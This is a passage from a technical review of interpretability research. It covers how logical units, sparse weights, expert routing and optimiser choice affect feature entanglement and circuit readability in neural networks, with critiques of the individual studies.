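Oskin gave these units a quarter of the weights in each block and compared the result with an ordinary model of the same size, 125 million weights. After two passes through the training text, perplexity was 18.36, against 18.32 for the ordinary model (lower is better), and accuracy on a grammar test was 79.0%, against 82.3%. Oskin attributes the deficit to capacity. A unit's two outputs always add up to A, so they provide one independent feature and one product, whereas two ordinary neurons provide two independent features.

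The formula shows how a unit combines A and B but not what they represent, and most As and Bs were still polysemantic. Fewer than ten units in the model met a strict test for readable two-part logic, almost all of them in the first layer. Elsewhere, B often stayed near 0.5 and the unit acted as an ordinary single-input neuron. Removing one readable unit had almost no effect because other units carried the same feature, but removing the feature's direction from the first layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The design therefore does not separate directions or confine a feature to one neuron.

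With the same architecture, the training task determined how much of the available logic the network used. When Oskin trained small networks to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, the share of units using both A and B rose from 0.6% to 47.5% as the networks mastered the task. In the language model, the use of both values declined throughout training.

Another version added units that keep a fading record of whether a feature occurred earlier in the sentence. Some became readable grammar detectors, such as units that responded to a comparative like "taller" and helped to predict "than". These units raised the grammar score to 81.0%, but Oskin estimates that the readable mechanism makes up only a few per cent of the network. All these language-model comparisons used a single random seed.

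This method could not train a fully logical network. A half-logical model finished training after one pass with a perplexity of 21.6, compared with 19.0 for the ordinary model. Every model with a larger logical share eventually became unstable, and the fully logical one failed after about 16,000 of the planned 273,000 steps.

### Readable classes, mixed features

The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) builds interpretability into the last layer of an image classifier. It typically links each class to at most five features, with weights of either 0 or 1. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MonoQPM* that these simple links rule out superposition in the final features because they cannot decode a class from overlapping directions, but the features were still polysemantic.

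The QPM has fewer features than classes, so several classes must share each feature. Ideally, each feature would represent one concept that its classes have in common, such as a red head. But a feature can also lower the loss by responding to two unrelated concepts, each found in a different group of classes. When Norrenbrock and colleagues trained the QPM on a mixture of bird and car pictures, it assigned some features to both birds and cars. Two concepts that share a feature in this way have exactly the same direction in the final layer.

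MonoQPM splits such features after training. It records which ReLU neurons in earlier layers are active when a feature responds, groups the pictures with similar patterns, and treats each group as a separate concept. It separated birds from cars perfectly in three architectures, without labels for the two collections. The network therefore kept the information separate in earlier layers and merged it only at the end.

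To test whether the split was useful, Norrenbrock and colleagues had the models list possible classes for each picture, with the correct class guaranteed to be on the list at a chosen rate. On ImageNet, at a rate of 88%, MonoQPM's lists were 66% as long as the QPM's. MonoQPM's classification loss was 1.36, close to the QPM's 1.35, but both were well above the 0.96 of the standard network from which the QPM was made. On bird pictures, the loss was 0.69 for both interpretable models and 0.53 for the standard one.

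MonoQPM's split describes an entangled layer more clearly and removes some of the resulting errors, but it leaves the underlying network unchanged, including the features and their directions. MonoQPM also uses the original class scores to decide which concept is present in a new picture, so its concepts are not independent detectors.

Norrenbrock and colleagues also varied the number of features and how many were linked to each class. They generally found more concepts per feature when more classes shared it, which is consistent with the shortage argument. But the average stayed above two concepts per feature in every configuration, even when features were least scarce.

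## Sparse weights and expert routing

Limiting which parts of a network interact restricts feature mixing more directly than widening a layer, which gives features more dimensions but still lets each neuron mix as many of them as before. In a weight-sparse network, most weights are zero, so each neuron combines only a few signals. A mixture of experts keeps its connections but passes each input through only a few of many subnetworks, so features that go to different subnetworks cannot interfere inside them.

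Suppose a layer passes two features to two neurons. Giving each feature its own neuron takes two non-zero weights. Rotating the features by 45 degrees takes four, so a limit of two weights rules out the rotated code even when the loss doesn't penalise it. The limit doesn't prevent all sharing, since one neuron with two incoming weights can still respond to two unrelated features.

### Training with most weights at zero

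Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Most had eight layers. The blocks of a transformer pass information through a shared vector, the residual stream, which had 2,048 entries, called channels, in most of these models. Each block reads from some channels and adds its results to others.

At each training step, AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, first updates all the weights. The method then keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing those farthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero. AdamW still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a missing connection can return if its next update is large enough. The network starts fully connected, and the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one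 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

This procedure changes the architecture and the training rule together, because the optimiser determines the wiring during training. The similarity-based pruning of image-drawing networks instead deleted whole neurons after training.

Gao and colleagues also needed to keep only the largest quarter of activations at most points in the network, limit the size of the gradients, and raise the learning rate as the number of weights fell. They left every neuron at least four weights, because neurons with too few tend to stop activating. They included simple, repetitive code in the training text, hoping it would make circuits easier to see in small models, but did not test how much it contributed.

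### Finding and checking a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could perform it.

Gao and colleagues' pruning method attaches a switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. Turning a switch off freezes its node at the node's average activation over the training data. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the switches to lower both the task loss and the number of active nodes. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. They measured the size of the pruned network by the number of edges, which are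 the non-zero weights between surviving nodes.

The researchers tested whether each circuit was both sufficient and necessary for its task. A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task when every other node is frozen, which the target loss guarantees. It is necessary if freezing only the circuit severely damages performance. The circuits passed both tests. However, the sufficiency test included an adjustment made outside the model, in which the researchers rescaled and shifted the pruned model's final scores. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

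### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely:

1. An early MLP block writes two signals to the residual stream at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head looks back from the end of the string. Its query, the signal that determines what it looks for, is a positive constant. The detector serves as the key that the query matches, so the head attends to the opening mark.
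3. The head copies the second signal from that position to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

The four components that perform this task have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could serve other purposes. When Gao and colleagues examined the nodes across the full range of training text, some responded to exactly one concept, but others did not.

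Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens (words or pieces of code) but only 0.05 over forty, so the circuit should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. The complete model made this error, as did dense models (ordinary models with almost no zero weights) of similar ability. A successful prediction on new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than the pruned circuit's score on the inputs used to find it.

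### Smaller circuits at the same loss

Across the tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with a comparable loss on the training text. A test of entanglement needs to compare models at equal loss, and this comparison comes close. But the sparse model required much more computation, so the result does not show what sparsity would achieve with the same amount of computation.

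Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions of code better, because the model could spread the same number of connections over more neurons. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

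Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and zeros scattered through a block save little work. The researchers see room for improvement, but they argue that sparse networks can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list both the extra computation and this size limit as open problems.

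The short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by one of the researchers behind the method, explains that the researchers accept the downside of having to train a new model in return for clean circuits. Sparse weights guarantee that there are no interference weights, which are connections between features that serve no purpose and exist only because the features overlap.

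Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They connected the two with "bridges", small networks that translate the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention and MLP block. The training rewards accurate translation, as well as correct predictions when one model runs the first layers and the other runs the rest.

In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two tests are only a preliminary demonstration that a bridge can help find and change a particular signal in a dense model. The bridge leaves the dense model's weights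 and feature directions unchanged, so it does not disentangle the model.

### Small circuits and the whole network

Gao and colleagues infer from the small size of each circuit that their models keep tasks separate. But 20 small circuits could all run through the same few neurons. Testing this requires damaging one task's circuit and measuring the effect on the other tasks, as Li and Subramani did to calculate their specificity gap. The 20 tasks are also very simple, and the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand partly for their apparent simplicity. They acknowledge that in circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

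Pruning can also give misleading results. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on short children's stories. In two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. In the third task, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The main result mostly held, although the models did not have equal numbers of non-zero weights.

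Drori then tested whether the circuits matched how the complete models worked. The correct pronoun in sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he" depends on the name. Drori replaced this task with a nonsense version, in which a male name must lead to "is" and a female name to "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer more than 95% of the time. The real task needed a smaller circuit, of about ten nodes, but pruning had still produced a mechanism for something the model had never learned.

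Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In the pruning data, the two people always had opposite genders, so predicting the pronoun from the opposite of the second person's gender also worked. One complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender, so it was not relying on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of their circuits used only the shortcut. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive for male names in the complete model and negative for female names in the pruned one.

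Freezing thousands of nodes changes the inputs to the remaining nodes, and the method can select a set whose removal happens to produce the desired answer. Drori froze the removed nodes at zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post suggests a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove.

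Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. But the sixteenfold difference depends on this kind of pruning. Until researchers repeat the comparison with a more faithful method, the difference shows that a small working circuit is easier to extract from a sparse model, and only suggests that the model's own mechanisms are that small.

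The dense baseline may also be less entangled than researchers have assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that an ordinary language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sample non-zero weights from a model's MLP blocks and ask whether a short rule can predict where each one matters in ordinary text. This approach avoids both the chosen tasks and the pruning.

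They first set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then reads the most affected passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

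They also calculate the inverse, which is the recovery when the weight is kept only where the rule does not apply. For example, if the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010, a loss of 2.002 with the weight kept only where the rule applies gives a recovery of 0.8. A loss of 2.009 with the weight kept everywhere else gives an inverse of 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.8, and a weight passes if it scores at least 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically, because a rule that always applied would have full recovery without explaining anything about the weight.

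The strictest test required a rule to work reliably across ten new samples of text:

| Model | Training text | Weights that pass on one new sample (%) | Weights that pass reliably on ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, from OpenAI | Python code | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight-sparse, from Drori | Short stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, from Drori | Short stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | Varied text | 5.0 | 0.4 |

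The two story models are the best comparison because they were trained on the same text. The models in the first and last rows also differ in size and data. Even the story models differ in width as well as sparsity. Drori describes a dense model with 128 residual stream channels and 1.4 million weights, while the sparse model that matches the reported sparsity has 1,024 channels and 0.5 million non-zero weights. Width may therefore account for part of the gap.

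Individual weights also matter less in a dense model. Few of the weights sampled from the dense models changed the loss by as much as 0.0001 when removed, and it is hard to find a rule for an effect so close to the measurement noise. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights above this threshold passed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better in a comparison of weights with similar effects on the loss, so effect size does not explain the whole gap between sparse and dense models.

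The test covers far more of the network than a few chosen circuits, and sparse models still score better. But at least 85% of their non-zero weights lacked a reliable rule. Some of these weights might have a role that the rules could not express, because most rules referred only to the current word or its neighbours. The score also depends on which language model writes the rules. Changing it shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it does. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate weights covered one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so a single label for a neuron can hide several more specific functions.

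### Limiting active neurons

A network can also keep all its connections and limit how many neurons respond to each token. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested this with 35 five-layer language models trained on children's stories. The models differed in the width of their MLP blocks and the number of neurons that could be active, but shared the same data, data order, optimiser and random seed. This makes the study a cleaner test of architecture than most comparisons of language models.

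In the main model, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block pass on a signal. Another language model read the passages that most activated each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, described the neuron, and then used the description to predict whether it would respond to new passages. Random guessing would score 0.5 on these predictions.

| Model | MLP neurons per block | Accuracy of descriptions |
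|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |

At equal loss, limiting the active neurons raised accuracy by 0.26. Widening a dense model 32 times raised it by only 0.10, which supports the view that extra neurons alone do not separate features. The price of sparsity was width, since the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the dense model's loss. Across the grid, the loss was roughly proportional to

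(width)^−0.038 × (active neurons)^−0.015

By this formula, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same.

During training, Korznikov and colleagues also reset neurons that had almost stopped responding, which helps keep a wide, sparse layer in use. Their scores concern polysemantic neurons, not overlap between directions. For 14 of 15 prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons (median 12) that kept at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word. These circuits have the same limits as Gao and colleagues' circuits and cover even less, because each explains only one prediction.

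### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture of experts applies a similar limit to whole groups of neurons. It replaces the MLP block with several smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that chooses among them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix to get one score per expert, then turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. The k experts with the highest fractions process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

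output = Σₑ gₑ Eₑ(x)

Here Eₑ(x) is the output of expert e, and gₑ is its fraction, which is zero for experts that the router did not choose. Many training procedures add a load-balancing loss, which penalises the router for sending most tokens to the same few experts.

Developers use expert routing for efficiency, since a model can have many weights but use only a small share of them, its active parameters, on each token. If routing also separated features, it would do so without the enormous amount of computing that sparse weights require. Developers don't specify which topic belongs to which expert, whereas some other methods use masks to assign each topic's gradients to chosen parameters.

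### Superposition among toy experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, adapted Elhage and colleagues' tied autoencoder to a mixture of experts. Each expert has its own bottleneck and is trained to reconstruct all the features. Two features stored in different experts cannot interfere directly. But if an input contains both and is routed to only one expert, that expert must store both or fail to reconstruct one.

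One construction in the paper avoids this problem by using a separate expert for every possible combination of active features. This takes 190 experts for 20 features with two active at a time, and more than 75 million for 100 features with five active. Real models can't have an expert for every combination, so their experts must store features in combinations that share space.

To measure superposition, the researchers calculated the number of features per dimension:

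features per dimension = (1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Wᵉ is the weight matrix of expert e, m is the number of dimensions in each expert, and pₑ measures how often the router uses that expert. A fully represented feature adds about 1 to ‖Wᵉ‖², so the result exceeds 1 when experts store more features than they have dimensions. With 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total, the dense network had the most features per dimension, followed by the networks with four and ten experts. With twenty experts, the number was close to 1 or below.

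The dense network reconstructed the features better at every sparsity level, so the comparison is not at equal loss. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The dense network could also use all 20 dimensions on every input, whereas the expert networks used only four or five.

The paper's measure of superposition is ambiguous because it describes pₑ in two ways. If pₑ is the share of inputs that use expert e, the shares add up to k, the number of experts active at a time, and dividing by k correctly gives an average. But the paper also describes pₑ as the expert's average routing weight. Those weights add up to 1, so dividing by k would make superposition look k times too low. The networks with four, ten and twenty experts had one, two and five active at a time, so the apparent benefit of more experts depends on which definition the researchers used. The comparison between the dense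 network and the four-expert network is unaffected, because k is 1 for the four-expert network.

Chaudhari and colleagues also repeated the phase diagrams with two or three features and one active expert. The dense networks again switched abruptly between codes, but most changes were gradual in networks with several experts. In this test, each expert was as large as the whole dense network, so the expert networks had more total capacity. This may explain why they kept features that the dense network dropped.

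The router's starting weights strongly influenced which features got their own directions. In networks with 20 features and four experts, the researchers set the router to send each expert a particular feature at first. Each expert ended up giving only that feature a direction free of overlap. When each expert started with five random features instead, it separated only the most important of them. The data and architecture were the same in both cases.

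In a larger test with ten experts per network, 461 of 1,000 randomly initialised experts had no cleanly separated feature. Assigning each expert a group of features at initialisation reduced this to 335. Routing therefore makes separation possible in these networks but does not ensure it, even with a favourable start.

### Single neurons in real experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 trained language models. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming terms and LaTeX formatting, with probes that could use between one and 64 neurons. They trained probes on every layer of each model, and on every expert in the models that had them, and kept the best result for each concept.

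Probes on expert neurons did better than probes on dense layers, and the difference was largest when the probe could use only one neuron. Many concepts could be read almost perfectly from a single neuron in an expert, but not from one in a dense layer. The models that used the smallest share of their experts on each token scored highest. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

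Herbst and colleagues matched the models by active parameters and, where possible, by family, but did not train them on the same data with the same settings, so the models differ in more than routing. The best control compares OLMoE-1B-7B, an expert model with one billion of its seven billion weights active, with the dense OLMo-7B. The expert model scored higher, so its advantage did not come from having more weights in total, but differences in training data or procedure could still contribute.

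The method also favours expert models in two ways. First, a layer with 64 experts gives the researchers 64 chances to find a good probe, compared with one in a dense layer. Second, they tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. They had balanced the examples before this filtering, which can upset the balance. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.97. On balanced examples the same probe would get 0.67. The router may therefore explain part of an apparently monosemantic neuron's success. A fairer test would retrain the models on identical data, rebalance the examples for each expert and choose the best probe on separate data.

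### Mixed topics within an expert

An expert may combine unrelated functions even if its individual neurons are cleaner. Herbst and colleagues argue, however, that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each of several hundred experts, and most descriptions distinguished the expert's text from other text with an F1 score above 0.8.

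Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reach a different conclusion in *RouterInterp*, where the experts they studied were more coherent than chance but far from having a single topic. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if the expert handled one topic, and into about 16.6 clusters on average if the features were unrelated. The actual averages were 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B.

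The disagreement may come from the groups' methods, since both studied the same model, OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues based each description of an expert on the 20 passages where its output was largest, which may reveal the expert's strongest function but miss weaker ones. Lasy and colleagues examined what causes the router to choose an expert.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that routing creates a form of superposition. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as rare features can share a dimension. Load balancing may add to the mixing, because when a small batch is mostly about medicine, the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to spread medical tokens over many experts. This effect seems less likely to explain the mixing in OLMoE, which trained on batches of four million tokens.

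Other studies find that experts do not match human topics well. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that in three models a small group of experts received most of the routing weight whatever the subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that experts do specialise, but according to the geometry of the model's activations, which need not match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective to make them match.

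Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison of expert and dense language models in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained a five-layer model of each kind, with the same number of active parameters, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. They then compared the outputs of the third layer using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one set of features. They found 910 features specific to the expert model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared by both.

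The researchers take this as a sign that the expert model learns fewer but more specialised features. However, the features found only in that model were active more often than the shared ones, which is hard to reconcile with narrow specialisation. The crosscoder also counted some features as shared although they pointed in opposite directions in the two models. The comparison controls the data better than the study of finished models does. But a model can have fewer features because it leaves some out, and the count does not measure how much the remaining ones overlap.

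## What the optimiser, weight decay and initialisation change

A network with a fixed architecture can fit the same training data equally well with many sets of weights. The optimiser, weight decay and the random starting weights determine which set training finds. For instance, the wide toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues reached the same loss with mostly monosemantic or mostly polysemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate.

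### Three ways to turn a gradient into a step

The gradient G of a weight matrix W records how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it, where η is the learning rate:

W ← W − ηG

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient from a small batch of examples. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, M for its gradient and V for its squared gradient, and divides one by the square root of the other:

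W ← W − η M / (√V + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Because each weight has its own divisor, a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

Muon treats the matrix as a whole. It also averages the gradient, then factorises the average into PΣRᵀ. Here P and R contain perpendicular directions, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of the gradient along each pair of directions. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to 1:

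W ← W − η PRᵀ

Weight decay can accompany any of these rules. In its usual form it multiplies W by a number slightly below 1 at each step.

A 2 × 2 gradient G with rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), where each column belongs to one neuron, shows how the rules differ. On its first step, Adam replaces each nonzero entry with its sign. If the same layer is described on axes rotated by about 37 degrees, the gradient becomes GQ, where Q has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and GQ has rows (3.2, −2.4) and (0.6, 0.8). The last column of the table shows each rule's step on the rotated axes, rotated back for comparison.

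| Rule | Step on the original axes | Step on the rotated axes, rotated back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (4, 0), (0, 1) | (4, 0), (0, 1) |
| Adam, first step | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1.4, −0.2), (0.2, 1.4) |
| Muon, without averaging | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |

Gradient descent and Muon take the same step on both sets of axes. Adam takes a different step after the rotation and changes two weights whose gradient was zero on the original axes.

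This matters where a rotation leaves the network's output unchanged. A ReLU rules that out for its own neurons, but a transformer's residual stream allows it, and so do two weight matrices with nothing between them. In those places the loss does not favour one set of axes, so any preference must come from something other than the loss.

### Nine optimisers on the same measurements

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested how much this affects the final solution. The model was a product of two matrices, UVᵀ, which stays the same when U and V are multiplied by the same rotation. It was trained to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix from about 460 measurements, each a random weighted sum of the entries. The true matrix had rank 3, so three directions account for all its columns, but infinitely many other matrices also fitted the measurements.

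All nine optimisers fitted the measurements almost perfectly but found different matrices. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one divisor for all weights take steps that rotate with the axes. At their best learning rates, these four came closer to the true matrix than the five that treat weights separately. The relative error was 0.57 for Adam and 0.20 for its shared-divisor version, which needed about eight times as many steps.

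Dependence on the axes explains only part of this gap. When Singh gave each row of the matrices its own divisor, the steps rotated with the axes again, but the error fell only to 0.46. Most of the remaining gap came from rows still having different step sizes. On larger problems, two of the nine optimisers no longer fitted the grouping.

Attention heads have the same symmetry, because only the product of the query and key matrices affects where a head attends. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that started with identical outputs but differed by a rotation of their query and key axes. With SGD, the pairs stayed identical apart from rounding errors. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and their query–key products ended 56% apart.

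These experiments show that Adam's solution depends on a choice of axes that does not affect the loss. They measured accuracy and rank, so they do not show which optimiser gives less entangled features.

### Strong features first, or all at once

The optimiser also affects the order in which a network learns patterns, even when the training data arrive in random order. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study two-layer linear networks with small starting weights. Gradient descent learns the main patterns in the data one at a time, after a delay proportional to 1/s, where s is the pattern's strength. A simplified Muon learns all of them at the same rate and finishes each in a time proportional to √s. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, the delay under gradient descent is four times as long for the weaker pattern as for the stronger one, while simplified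 Muon finishes the weaker pattern in half the time it needs for the stronger one.

To see whether this matters in an ordinary nonlinear network, the researchers trained a small image classifier on pictures that each showed a handwritten digit and one lit pixel, whose location also identified the digit. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel, and on pictures where the pixel's location matched a different digit.

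Two networks were trained on the same data with the same architecture, one with SGD and the other with Muon. When the digit and the pixel indicated different answers, the SGD network mostly followed the digit, while the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. The pixel is a spurious feature, because it predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere, so SGD gave the better result here.

Whether SGD or Muon did better depended on how bright the pixel was, so neither was better at ignoring spurious features in general. With a faint pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on digits alone, because the digit was the stronger feature and the network learned it first. With a bright pixel, SGD favoured the pixel and Muon did better.

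This experiment measured which feature the network relied on, not whether the two features were entangled. Linear probes recovered both features perfectly from the last hidden layer under either optimiser, so neither network had discarded either feature.

#### Shared solutions and separate ones

Another of their experiments is more relevant to shared circuits. A linear network connected seven input sources to seven outputs through one hidden layer. Each input had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4 and had to produce the same four answers at every output. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairings, and SGD and simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly.

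The SGD network also gave the right answers for the 35 unseen pairings, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the size of the underlying task. It had apparently found one mechanism for all the sources. The other network failed on the unseen pairings, and its hidden layer had a much higher rank, which suggests that the network had memorised the pairings separately. Dragutinović and colleagues did not trace the circuits, so the evidence for sharing is indirect. If this reading is right, the more shared solution worked better for this task.

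They found a similar pattern in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers. It was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled unseen steps of −2 nearly as well as steps of 2, but it did not when trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW.

The advantage of SGD disappeared when the researchers used the standard loss for language models, added layer normalisation or MLP blocks, or made the attention heads smaller. Nearly all language models use that loss and layer normalisation, or close equivalents, and most have MLP blocks, so the result may not carry over to them.

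Neither weight decay nor any of four curricula that introduced the steps gradually helped Muon on this task. Gradually switching on the weights instead of the data helped AdamW, but only at some learning rates. An ordered curriculum therefore did not reproduce the order in which SGD trained the weights.

### Better features are not necessarily separate ones

The results look more favourable to Muon in larger networks. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers and two GPT-2-style language models. For each architecture, they kept the data and training budget the same and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser.

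Networks trained with Muon had the best average results on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures and on text with typing errors. Their image features also transferred to four other datasets at least as well as those learned with Adam or SGD, when the networks were frozen and only a new output layer was trained.

To find out why, Ruan and colleagues measured the effective rank of the activations, which estimates how many directions they use. If σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of activations, then

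effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 4 and 1 give 1.25. The effective rank averaged over the layers of a vision transformer was 1.9 with Adam, 3.4 with SGD and 6.9 with Muon. In the smaller language model, it was 11.1 with Adam and 16.0 with Muon.

Features can be entangled even when effective rank is high. Five equally frequent, independent features arranged as a regular pentagon have the highest effective rank possible in two dimensions, although no two of their directions are perpendicular. Effective rank also stays the same when the neuron axes are rotated, so it cannot detect polysemantic neurons. Ruan and colleagues therefore measured feature quality, not entanglement.

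They also compared their trained networks at equal budgets, not equal loss. They do prove that, at equal loss, Muon gives a higher effective rank and a wider gap between the right class and the alternatives, but only for a one-layer linear classifier whose inputs have a simple structure. A high rank is also not always desirable, since a low rank in the hidden weights went with better generalisation in the routing experiment.

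Lower loss does not guarantee better features either. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) trained a single layer of 64 units on handwritten digits without labels. At the highest of four learning rates, Adam reached a lower loss than SGD (−1,420 against −967), but a linear probe identified the digit no more accurately from the Adam network (93.1%) than from the SGD network (93.5%).

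This comparison also measures only feature quality, and the test leaves little room for scores to differ. Oursland notes that a linear classifier gets about 92% right from the raw pixels, so a probe could score well on features that add very little.

### Privileged axes and outlier channels

Adam's dependence on the axes visibly affects language models. In large transformers, a few channels of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than those in any other channel. This is surprising because nothing in the loss favours individual channels, so features should spread over many of them.

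In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights. A typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 channels. To avoid choosing a cutoff for outliers, they measured the effect using the kurtosis of each activation vector, calculated across its channels rather than across inputs for one feature. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. If 1,279 channels have values of 1 or −1 and the remaining one has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 73.

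The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated them. Replacing layer normalisation with a version that does not depend on the axes left the outliers in place. Rounding errors were also an unlikely cause, because rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss.

Elhage and colleagues then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the model without the rotation, but its outliers appeared only on the axes that the layers used for computation, not in the stream itself. This left Adam as the main suspected cause of the outliers, although they did not test another optimiser.

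Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, made that comparison with a model of 12 million weights, trained on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. They trained to the same loss with both optimisers, which took about 16 times as many steps with SGD. The extra training is one reason SGD is hard to use in practice. Dragutinović and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with it.

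#### Removing the outliers

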